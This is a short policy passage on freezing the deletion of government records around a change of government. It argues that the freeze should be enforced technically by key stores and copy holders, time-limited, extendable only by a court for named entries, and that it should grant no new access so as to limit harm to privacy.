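The ministry must not be able to switch the freeze off. If the freeze is only an instruction to the ministry's own administrators, a minister can reverse it with another instruction. The key stores and the holders of the copies should apply it themselves, using software that blocks all deletion until the freeze ends. The new government should not be able to end it early either, since new rulers also destroy records. Keeping the freeze in place until a year after the handover would give investigators time to find out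 what exists, and former officials time to ask that entries that might clear them be kept.

Freezing deletion adds little to storage costs, but the harm to privacy is more serious. Files that should have expired are kept for another year or more, and a government that wants to keep files on its citizens could prolong the freeze by declaring one crisis after another. The freeze should therefore stop only deletion and give nobody new access to the records. It should also have a fixed maximum length, which only a court can extend, and only for named entries.
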